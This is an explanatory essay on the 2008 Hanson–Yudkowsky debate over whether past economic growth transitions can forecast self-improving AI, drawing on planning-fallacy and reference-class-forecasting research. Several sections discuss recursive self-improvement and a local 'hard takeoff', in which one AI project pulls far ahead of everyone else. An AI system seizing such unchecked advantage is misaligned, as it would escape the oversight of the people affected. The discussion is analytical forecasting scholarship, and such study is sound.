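# When Past Cases Can Predict Self-Improving AI: Surface Analogy, Shared Causes and the Outside View

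## The 2008 disagreement and the terms it uses

In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used earlier upheavals, such as farming and industry, to forecast how machine intelligence would change the world economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, answered that those upheavals were a poor guide because different causes would drive an AI that improves itself. The two argued about it, with long breaks, for about five years. The underlying disagreement was about when forecasters can reason from past cases to one that has no close precedent.

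Both men wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about the errors people make in judging evidence and how to correct them. Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. According to his author biography on Google Play, he had earlier spent nine years on AI research at Lockheed and NASA, and he had worked since 1988 on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked on machines that improve themselves and on what he called Friendly AI, roughly AI whose goals are good for people. MIRI, his employer, called him the foremost researcher on both subjects when it collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

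### Inside view and outside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view thinks through the details and workings of the case at hand, while one who takes the outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar cases turned out. The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Hanson cited a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo for them.

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) illustrates the difference with an invented student. She planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before it. She expects to finish her next assignment 8 days early. Her estimate is an inside view because it comes from imagining the work. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores her plan and predicts about one day, based on her record. If she protests that this time will be different,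 the forecaster can offer her a bet.

Her past assignments are the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster bases the estimate on. Her habit of expecting to finish sooner than such work has ever been finished is called the planning fallacy, and it is also common in kitchen renovations and software projects. The forecaster could have chosen a different reference class, such as the assignments of everyone on her course. The choice hardly matters with homework, because either class gives nearly the same answer, but it matters a good deal when two candidate classes give opposite predictions.

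A stricter definition of the outside view predates the 2008 disagreement. In October 2005, a message to the extropy-chat mailing list, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, passed on a passage in which the outside view considers only "classificatory variables with demonstrable predictive power". A classificatory variable is a feature used to sort cases, such as whether something is a student assignment, a kitchen renovation or an agricultural revolution. Giving several events the same label does not meet this definition unless someone has also shown that the label helps to predict. People prefer the inside view, even though the same passage reports Kahneman and Lovallo's opinion that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when forecasters apply both methods with equal skill.

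In practice, most estimates mix the inside and outside views. A contractor breaks a job into parts, which is inside-view work, and then prices each part from past jobs. In a comment under Yudkowsky's 2010 post, Hanson described the two views as a continuum along which forecasters use different kinds of abstraction. Those near the outside end use simple features that many people already know are useful, while those near the inside end use abstractions about inner workings, which need longer chains of inference.

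In *The Weak Inside View*, a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky used the title phrase for the kind of forecast he thought possible for AI. It means reasoning about causes that yields only a loose, qualitative prediction. For example, he predicted that some AI will eventually improve itself rapidly in one place without the whole world economy speeding up too, but he gave no date or rate. The student's "8 days" also comes from reasoning about causes, but it is a precise number based on a detailed plan. The experiments on planning tested forecasts like hers.

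### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that AI might improve itself is older than either man's career. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described in a 1965 paper an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quoted the passage as the starting point of his own work and added that many people had since questioned Good's "unquestionably".

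In recursive self-improvement, the process that drives the explosion, an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems carry out the next round. Ordinary technical progress already includes a partial version of this. Commenters on *The Weak Inside View* pointed out that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, so machines were already helping to make better machines. But in 2008 those computers weren't improving the brains of the engineers who used them. Yudkowsky was interested in the case where the system doing the thinking can reinvest its gains in more hardware for itself, faster processing and better algorithms.

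Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and might take ten years to do it. The philosopher David Chalmers saw the key issue as what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky described the same issue in terms of return on investment, and explained it using the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

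In a nuclear pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron through the fissions it causes. If *k* stays below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it stays above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Enrico Fermi's team brought their pile to *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission are delayed, coming from the decay of short-lived by-products. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which appear at once, *k* was 0.9946, so the pile could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons allowed. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a self-feeding process therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it feeds back.

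In a footnote, Yudkowsky warned that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intended no argument by analogy. He used the pile to name three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns on effort shrink so fast that the process stalls. For example, a system might gain only log(*w*) from an amount of work *w* on improving itself, then log(*w* + log(*w*)) after reinvesting that gain, and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. An "intelligence combustion" corresponds to *k* slightly above 1, which is how Yudkowsky characterised the world economy of recent decades. Any single AI then contributes little compared with billions of people, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed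 that this was a fair statement of it. An "intelligence explosion" corresponds to prompt *k* well above 1, where one system reinvests its gains on short timescales without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Writers have used the word "singularity" for different things. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treated "technological singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson used the word for any abrupt switch to a much faster pace of growth, so that farming and industry count as singularities too. His earlier work on machine intelligence concerned an economy in which computers run emulations, working copies of scanned human brains, that can do skilled labour. In Yudkowsky's summary, Hanson's equations gave a global economy with a doubling time on the order of months,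 but they did not include an agent smarter than any human, or the possibility that such an agent could invent smarter ones.

### The forecast and the objection

In *Outside View of Singularity* (20 June 2008), Hanson counted four past jumps to a faster mode of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He judged from their timing that another was perhaps overdue. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* the same month, he wrote that if the next jump followed the pattern of the last two, the world economy would soon double in between a week and a month, compared with about 15 years at the time (passage reprinted in Econlib, 2008).

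Yudkowsky replied the next day in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). He said that past cases support a forecast only when they and the new case have much the same causes, as when a new textbook runs late for the same reasons earlier ones did. When the inner workings differ greatly, he argued, a resemblance between outcomes does not give a reliable estimate, and people who rely on such resemblances cannot even settle which ones matter.

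The reply is a dialogue between Plato and an invented sceptic about life, death and sleep, and it does not mention AI. Yudkowsky made the application to AI explicit elsewhere. He was reacting partly to a passage near the end of Hanson's post that told readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception. In a comment replying to Hanson under the 2010 post, Yudkowsky wrote that the passage had frustrated him at the time because it labelled further argument as suspect and as a sign of wanting to show off.

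### What hangs on the answer

If Hanson's method works, we can use economic history to estimate how soon a change might come and how fast the economy would then grow. Without it, planners have much less to go on, since Yudkowsky did not claim he could supply better numbers. Neither man expected business as usual, and an economy that doubled every month would be very different from today's.

They also disagreed about who would be ahead when the change came. Hanson expected the speed-up to spread through the economy, with many firms and countries gaining from it and trading with one another. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to improve so quickly that it would get far ahead of everyone else, which people now call a local hard takeoff, or "foom".

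Hanson sharpened the issue in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which appears at the start of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. The company believes it has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance, and then why a small team of AI minds should be any more believable. Yudkowsky replied briefly in the comments that the innovation would have to be of the same order as the ones on Hanson's list, and that farming set too low a standard.

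A few days later Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, including how much a few crucial design choices matter, how easily information leaks to rivals, and whether firms need one another's products. He observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but that success was much less lopsided in the transitions to farming and industry. He thought success had become less lopsided mainly because information leaked more easily, and that this was a good sign for the future.

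As Yudkowsky described it, a shared speed-up would cause unprecedented disruption but unfold slowly enough to give people some chance to react. He did not regard a hard takeoff, in which one system pulls far ahead, as bad in itself, and thought the outcome would depend strictly on that system's goals. This is one reason he cared so much about whether farming and industry were the right precedents. Someone who takes them as the model will probably worry about wages, investment and competition, while someone who does not may think the goals of the first self-improving system matter more.

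### The main texts in order

- June 2008: Hanson publishes "Economics of the Singularity" in IEEE Spectrum.
- 20 June 2008: Hanson posts *Outside View of Singularity* on *Overcoming Bias*.
- 21 June 2008: Yudkowsky replies on the same blog with *The Outside View’s Domain*.
- 22 June 2008: Yudkowsky follows it with "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes", a date that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, gives in a rerun of the old posts.
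- 12 November 2008: Hanson opens a longer debate with the UberTool post.
- 18 November 2008: Yudkowsky posts *The Weak Inside View*.
- 19 November 2008: Hanson answers with *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, and Yudkowsky responds the next day with "Whence Your Abstractions?".
- 24 February 2010: Yudkowsky posts *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* on LessWrong, the site to which he had moved his writing, and Hanson objects in the comments.
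- 2011: the two debate in person at Jane Street, a trading firm.
- 2013: Yudkowsky writes *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a technical report for MIRI, which also publishes the debate as a book, with a transcript of the 2011 event.

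## When past cases improve a forecast: the experiments

The late textbook in Yudkowsky's reply is based on a real one, which Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from one of his books. In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to design it and write the textbook. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters and had taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long the team would need to give the ministry a finished draft. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

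Next he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could not think of one that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average in skills and resources. A few minutes earlier, Fox had written down much the same optimistic guess as everyone else, because he had not thought to apply what he knew about other teams to his own. The team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

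Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke" and admits that Fox's recollections fell short of scientific standards. He claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases gives forecasters a rough idea of the answer, which in this case was nowhere near two years. Divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies delayed his team. Other teams presumably had their own setbacks, but their projects were also long and dependent on many people, and something usually goes wrong in projects of that kind.

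### A correction for intuitive forecasts

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; published 1979) sets out a procedure for using such records. It argues that forecasters rely on the details of a case, even when these are scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out. When predicting a novel's sales, for example, they focus on its author and plot and give too little weight to how novels usually sell.

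This makes planners optimistic, partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no strike, late delivery or freak weather delays it. If a project faces twenty independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A planner who considers the hazards one at a time can reasonably dismiss each and still be wrong about the project. Past completion times already include the effect of whatever went wrong, so a forecaster who starts from them doesn't need to list the hazards.

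The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are on record, or that someone can estimate with reasonable confidence.
2. Estimate the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate of the case at hand.
4. Judge how predictable such outcomes are. The measure is ρ, the correlation between experts' predictions and what actually happens, which is 0 when predictions are worthless and 1 when they track outcomes perfectly.
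5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, keeping only the fraction ρ of the distance between them.

As a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an expert thinks a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher has no record from which to calculate ρ, so the analyst asks how often the expert could pick the better seller from two manuscripts. The expert says 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough estimate of ρ. The corrected sales estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the expert picked correctly only 60% of the time, ρ would be about 0.2 and the corrected estimate would be 5,600. At 50%, which is chance, ρ would be 0 and the estimate would be the class average.

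Shrinking the distance by exactly ρ corrects a common error in intuitive prediction. An editor who ranks a manuscript in the top 5% of those he has read tends to predict sales in the top 5% as well, which would make sense only if his impressions correlated perfectly with sales. If the correlation is ρ, then on the usual linear assumptions, manuscripts he rates two standard deviations above average will sell, on average, only 2ρ standard deviations above average. Kahneman and Tversky applied the same reasoning to the range around an estimate. If ρ is 0.4, the range for a particular book should be √(1 − 0.4²), or about 92%, as wide as the range for its whole class, so the expert's knowledge of the book narrows the range by only 8%.

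Kahneman and Tversky recognized that an expert could object that their procedure will hardly ever predict an outcome more extreme than any seen before, which is an important objection for forecasts of upheaval. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary cases exceptional. The reply is sound for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, because avoiding many mistakes can make up for missing one best-seller. It is harder to apply to an event that happens only once.

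The formula also takes the reference class as given. It has a term for how well the expert's impressions track outcomes within the class, but none for the chance that the case belongs to a different class. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that although their experience suggested the procedure was feasible, nobody had evaluated it systematically.

### Students and their deadlines

Much of the experimental evidence on the planning fallacy goes back to five studies of students in Canada, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). In the first, 37 psychology students nearing the end of their honours theses predicted when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished during the study had expected to take 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate. They had also predicted a date assuming everything went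 as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and outcome. Inside-view predictions were therefore fairly good for ranking the students, but about 70% of the predicted dates were too early.

A second study asked 104 students about ordinary tasks they meant to do within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They expected to finish academic tasks in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and expected to finish the others in 5.0 days but took 9.2. On average they were about 70% sure of finishing by the dates they predicted, but around 40% did. In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while making a prediction. Plans for the task ahead made up 71% of what they mentioned, and past experiences 7%.

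The third study also asked the students to explain one occasion when they had finished later than expected and one when a friend had. Independent raters judged that the students attributed their own lateness to more temporary causes, specific to that occasion, than their friend's lateness. The students were in effect saying that the past case had different causes from the next one. Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson has the same form, which partly explains why Hanson warned his readers to expect excuses. The resemblance doesn't show whether the objection is right, because sometimes the causes really are different. Buehler and colleagues pointed out that their students may have chosen to recall occasions that were truly exceptional.

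The fourth study tried to correct the error. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. A control group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did that and also worked out the date on which they would finish if they kept to their usual habit. They then wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, in which they finished on that date.

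| | Control | Recalled past assignments | Recalled them and linked them to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Remembering the past made no reliable difference by itself. Linking it to the task removed the optimism on average, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students were now too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own past work to predict more accurately.

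The same study also gives a reason not to ignore the details of a case entirely, because the students' own forecasts, though optimistic, were more accurate on average than forecasts based only on their past record would have been. The students said that they usually finished assignments 1.3 days before the deadline. A forecaster who relied only on that record would have predicted about 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 for the two-week deadline. The students actually took an average of 4.3 and 9.1 days, so those forecasts would have been 1.4 and 3.6 days too high. The students' own predictions, averaged over the three groups, were 3.9 and 7.9 days, which were 0.4 and 1.2 days too low.

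The researchers did not know why the students finished this task so much earlier than they said they finished others. The students may have misremembered their habits, or an hour-long tutorial done for course credit may differ from the coursework they had in mind. If the second explanation is right, a reference class that looked obviously suitable ("short assignments with specific deadlines") gave a poor forecast because of a difference nobody had noticed.

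Outsiders did not do much better. In the fifth study, another 123 students each predicted when one of the control students would finish. These observers thought far more about obstacles and past performance than the people doing the work had. But where those people had underestimated the time, the observers overestimated it, predicting 8.5 days on average when the true figure was 6.8, and their errors were no smaller. Yudkowsky's own earlier post *Planning Fallacy* more confidently advises asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken and accepting the hideously long answer as true. The observers were fellow students with no special experience, so the study does not refute him, but it shows that outsiders can overcorrect.

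Two results from the same psychologists' later work, reported on the LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* page, fit the advice better. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it, which is also when they said they had finished earlier essays. A forecast based only on their record would have been exactly right. In the other, students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to be done more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to be done 4 days before. Both groups finished 3 days before, so imagining the details made the forecast worse.

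The introduction to *Backward planning*, a study of another possible remedy, lists later research that found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. But *Procrastination and the Planning Fallacy* (Pychyl, Morin and Salmon, 2000) found no general optimistic bias when it compared 32 undergraduates' study plans for the eight days before two exams with logs of what they did. That sample is small, and a plan for hours of study differs from a promise to finish something. Kevin Edward Thomas found in his thesis that people estimated a task's duration more accurately if they had already done all or much of the same task. His result matters more here because it concerns how alike the cases are.

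### From essays to tramlines

Construction projects differ from one another more than essays do, yet their record of meeting forecasts is at least as bad. Buehler and colleagues write that many people consider the Sydney Opera House the worst planning disaster. In 1957 its planners expected it to open early in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million.

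It would be hard to find a reference class for the cost of an opera house with a roof like that. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested forecasting a different quantity in such cases. The total costs of development projects in different technologies may not be comparable, but a forecaster can still compare the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets. A building's cost depends mainly on what is being built, while the overrun depends on how realistic its planners were, and planners of very different projects have a lot in common.

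Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, made this the basis of reference class forecasting. According to the project-management article *Planning for the planning fallacy*, he and his co-authors simplified the original procedure by taking a large sample of projects and comparing predicted costs with actual ones. An example with invented figures shows how planners can use such a sample without foreseeing what will go wrong with a particular project. Suppose a city expects a tramline to cost $100 million, and half of all comparable past projects overran by 30% or less, and four in five by 60% or less. A council willing to accept an even chance of overspending would budget $130 million, and one willing to accept only a one-in-five chance would budget $160 million.

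Planners have used the method on the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail, according to *The outside view*, a chapter in an online text on corporate decisions. In 2005 the American Planning Association recommended using it alongside traditional methods for non-routine projects. Adoption is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a city builds a tramline only once and no one can see what would have happened with a different forecast and budget.

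Psychologists and Flyvbjerg disagree somewhat about why budgets are too low. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article of the same title, Flyvbjerg (2013) praised their account of over-optimism but thought they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts by people who want a venture to start. In an earlier paper, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) offered delusion and deception as two separate explanations for these projects' poor record.

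Someone who only wants a budget may not need to know which explanation is right. Past overruns will predict the next one whether planners go on fooling themselves or promoters go on shading their figures to win approval. But the forecast relies on the cause staying in place, and would fail if, for instance, promoters started to pay for overruns themselves.

### Which past cases, and how much each should count

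In the student experiments the reference class was more or less obvious, but executives who forecast a film's takings or the return on an investment have to decide which earlier cases to consult, and they often consult very few. In an article for McKinsey Quarterly, Lovallo and his co-authors describe a studio head who based the forecast for a new film on a single earlier one.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared forecasting methods in two settings. The first was private equity, where firms buy stakes in companies and hope to sell them at a profit. An outside view based on a whole class of comparable investments did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. David Epstein's book *Range* describes what appears to be the same study. As Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* retells it, professionals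 forecast the return on a deal they were working on closely, then on outside deals they had looked at only briefly. On average, they expected a 50% higher return from their own deal, although the deals were very similar.

In the second test, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenue, comparing existing methods with one they called similarity-based forecasting, which uses a reference class but gives more weight to past cases that more closely resemble the present one. In its simplest form this is a weighted average. Suppose three earlier films took $20 million, $50 million and $200 million, and someone rates their similarity to the new film at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The plain average is $90 million. Multiplying each film's takings by its rating, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the ratings gives (18 + 30 + 20) ÷ 1.6, or $42.5 million, which is lower because the $200 million film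 gets the least weight. Similarity-based forecasting produced better forecasts in this test than regression models, which estimate from past data how much each feature of a film adds to its revenue.

Because the ratings decide the answer, their source matters a great deal. One way to discipline them is to check them against outcomes, as Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) did for company sales in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth*. For each company, they built a separate class of peers that resembled it on a chosen measure, then compared the spread of sales forecast from the peers with the spread that actually occurred. They selected the measure that gave the closest match, and past operating margins did particularly well. They could test the measures against thousands of company results, so they didn't have to argue about which resemblances were deep.

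This comes close to the strict 2005 definition of the outside view, in which only features with demonstrated predictive power may define a class. However, it needs many past cases with known outcomes. Fewer are available for tramlines, and the project-management blog post *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* criticizes people who use the method for paying too little attention to how they define similarity. Hanson's class of past growth jumps has four members, too few to hold some back and test which features predict the rest.

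### Ventures without precedent

Kahneman and his colleagues discussed novel cases several times, in ways that give some support to each side of the 2008 dispute. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo start from the observation that decision makers strongly tend to see their problems as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested in 1977 that this happens because detailed knowledge of a project, and deep involvement in it, hide how much it resembles others. On this account, the feeling that a case has no precedent is a symptom of the inside view and should make a forecaster suspicious.

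*Looking Outside*, a strategy+business article for managers of large projects, claims that the outside view helps most with non-routine ventures, though a good reference class is then harder to find. The argument has some force, since optimism probably does the most damage where people have the least experience to restrain it.

In a McKinsey Quarterly article, Lovallo and his co-authors describe how the British company EMI tried to sell the first CT scanners, a kind of machine no hospital had ever bought. EMI had the technology and the engineer who developed it, Godfrey Hounsfield, but it knew little about medical diagnostics or selling to hospitals. It decided to build those skills itself and took about five years to release a scanner. Rivals with similar X-ray technology and much better sales networks overtook it, and EMI lost money and left the market. Lovallo and his co-authors think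 a reference class would have helped EMI predict how the market would develop and choose a better way to enter it. They were writing with hindsight, and nobody made the forecast at the time. But although the scanner was new, many companies had entered an unfamiliar market with a good product and no sales force, and they could have served as the reference class.

On this reading, there is less conflict with Yudkowsky than there first seems to be. A venture can be new to a company, or to the world, and its outcome can still depend on familiar causes. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he objected that this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's much more than the invention of the Internet resembles the invention of agriculture. EMI's difficulties in selling to hospitals fall somewhere between these two cases, probably closer to Christmas shopping.

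Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some problems fit no reference class, even after every effort to find one. They called these problems "essentially unique" and in 1977 gave two examples: the demand for nuclear energy in 2000, and the date on which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. In such cases, they wrote, the expert has to rely exclusively on information about the case itself. Yudkowsky could have quoted this passage, in which the men who named the planning fallacy clearly recognise a limit to the outside view.

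Hanson could have quoted another passage from the same report. Kahneman and Tversky considered how to forecast England's share of the world market in personalised urban transport systems in 2000, a market with almost no history. They proposed to estimate England's present share in many different technologies, adjust for the long-term trend in its trade, and then ask how transport might compare. The technologies have little in common as machines, and the forecaster ignores nearly everything about how they work. This is quite close to how Hanson used past growth jumps. But there is reason to expect England's shares to move together, because they all depend on the same workforce, firms and trading position. Hanson and his opponent disagreed about whether farming, industry and a future of machine intelligence have any comparable causes in common. Kahneman and Tversky also only suggested the England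 method and reported no test of it.

Their evidence on confidence supports the same conclusion. When people gave ranges that they thought 98% certain to contain the true value of some quantity, the value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their stated confidence closely matched their results. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to forecasters repeatedly seeing the same patterns of indicators and soon learning what followed. Lovallo and Kahneman wrote in 2003, in a passage reproduced in *The outside view*, that choosing the right class takes both "art and science", though weather forecasters need little judgment to choose theirs.

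None of these experiments tested the outside view under the conditions of Hanson's forecast. Every target, from the essay to the film, had many closely similar cases, and the researchers could soon compare the forecast with the result. None of the experiments measured how well events predict others that had similar effects but came about in different ways. Someone could test this by gathering many old forecasts of inventions or social changes that were new at the time, made from loosely similar precedents, and scoring them against what happened.

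The inside views in these experiments were also all specific estimates from people with a stake in the answer. Students predicted dates, planners predicted costs and investors predicted rates of return. Yudkowsky's "weak inside view" of AI predicted only a direction, and he had no project of his own to finish on time. The experiments give good reason to distrust detailed plans and the people who make them, but no one in them was asked for a loose causal prediction like Yudkowsky's, so the accuracy of such predictions relative to a class average remains unmeasured.

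## Yudkowsky's condition: the same causes must be at work

Yudkowsky had stated his condition more than two years before the 2008 exchange. Hanson sent the October 2005 message about Kahneman and Lovallo's work. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he also asked whether people might overestimate technical change because they imagine how a particular innovation will come about and don't look up how long similar ones have taken.

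Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He wrote that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed. Repeated flips of one coin meet that standard, because every flip has the same chance of heads and no flip affects another. He did not count analogies with looser precedents as outside views, and he thought people usually chose them after deciding what the answer ought to be. He concluded that no outside view of AI's arrival date exists, and that anyone who named a date was "just... plain... screwed".

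Hanson objected that Kahneman and Lovallo's paper sets no such requirement. He proposed a reference class of all the cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had happened before. A researcher could count how many of those events happened and measure how long they took, which would give a useful estimate even without other information.

Yudkowsky replied in the same thread of *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison for Kahneman's textbook team, so nobody had needed to invent a class. He thought the outside view had worked for that reason. Hanson, however, had made up his class after the question came up, with a fair idea of what it would contain. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. For Yudkowsky, an outside view came from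 looking up "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

In his last message that day, also under *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson quoted Kahneman and Lovallo on people who see their own decisions as unique. He added that simple linear models often beat sophisticated human intuition even though the world isn't linear, and that a crude outside view is typically a big improvement for the same reason.

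Hanson was right about the paper, and student essays don't meet the coin-flip standard either, since assignments differ and a student may learn something from one late night. Yudkowsky had dropped the strict version by 2010. His complaint about hand-picked reference classes holds up better. Nobody keeps a register of supposedly unprecedented predictions, so someone would have to compile one, and a compiler who distrusts such predictions will remember the failures more easily. Fixing the inclusion rules in advance, and having people who don't know the purpose apply them, would reduce that bias, but someone with an opinion about AI would still choose the reference class.

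### Sleep, death and the candle

Yudkowsky developed the condition in *The Outside View's Domain*, starting from an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. According to the argument, waking comes from sleep, and sleep from waking, because the two are opposites. Life and death are also opposites, and death comes from life, so life must come from death, and our souls must exist in Hades, the Greek underworld. In the original, the listener agrees at each step. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato has read Kahneman and makes the argument himself to Phaecrinon, who replies that life and death are different things from sleeping and waking.

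Plato replies that software managers always say their project is different because they have better programmers, and textbook authors always think they are wiser than the last team. Research has shown that such people would do better to ignore the differences, he argues, so Phaecrinon should ignore them too. Phaecrinon answers that Kahneman generalized over cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while Plato is generalizing from one process to another that works differently. Plato sees this as another excuse.

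Phaecrinon then asks how anything can succeed for the first time. Engineers can calculate how a new kind of bridge will behave before anyone builds it. Very few of the possible arrangements of metal, tubes and explosive fuel would land on the Moon, and the engineers had to pick one of them in advance. Plato replies that they assume each screw will behave as screws always have, and that people trust engineering calculations because they have worked many times before. He thinks we should use the inside view only when the outside view supports it.

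Plato's reply is good, and Phaecrinon doesn't refute it. He treats it as an admission that the outside view has limits, and asks for one more. Greek philosophers have a poor record of generalizing from sleep to death, he says, so anyone who looks fairly at past results should be reluctant to extend the outside view between processes with very different causes.

He gives an example closer to the experiments. Someone who always finishes Christmas shopping one day early should not expect to finish a textbook one day early. Plato says this expectation sounds foolish only because we already know that textbooks run late. He suggests that a first-time author would have noticed the difference between the tasks but drawn the wrong conclusion, reasoning that shoppers can't control traffic and crowds but a writer controls the whole job. The example is invented, but it shows a real weakness in Phaecrinon's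 position. A forecaster who sees that two tasks have different causes still doesn't know which way to adjust, and can easily adjust the wrong way by relying on common sense.

Phaecrinon's most important example is a candle, which burns low, goes out, and doesn't light itself again the next day. He asks why life should be like sleep and not like a candle. Plato replies that life is self-evidently cyclical, because a man grows strong and then weakens again, as the Sun does each day. Plato also warns that allowing arguments about the reference class would ruin the outside view, because every manager would claim that their project belongs with those that finished on time.

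Both men have a point. The outside view can't restrain an optimist who is always free to dispute the choice of reference class, but if no one may dispute it, whoever names a class first wins. This problem hardly arose in the experiments, because any sensible choice of past essays gave much the same forecast. Sleep and the candle, however, give opposite forecasts, and no record of past cases shows which one to use.

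### The premises

Without the Greek setting, the argument against forecasting AI from growth history runs as follows:

1. In the cases where research favours the outside view, one kind of process produced both the past cases and the new one, with the same sorts of trouble each time.
2. The past cases predicted the new one because the process was the same.
3. When different processes produce two things, the things can share one feature and differ in the next.
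4. Forecasters who compare things across different processes can choose between classes that give conflicting answers, and they have no agreed way of choosing.
5. Self-improving AI would have very different causes from farming and industry.

If all five hold, statistics on past growth transitions cannot give a reliable forecast for AI.

None of the experiments asked anyone to forecast across very different processes, so they support the first premise but can't show that such forecasts fail. The second premise is a plausible explanation of the results. In Buehler's computer-tutorial study, the students' record with other assignments predicted their finishing times badly, perhaps because an unnoticed difference mattered. The fifth premise is a factual claim about AI. Yudkowsky supported it with four differences between AI and the human economy, such as minds that think at the speed of transistors.

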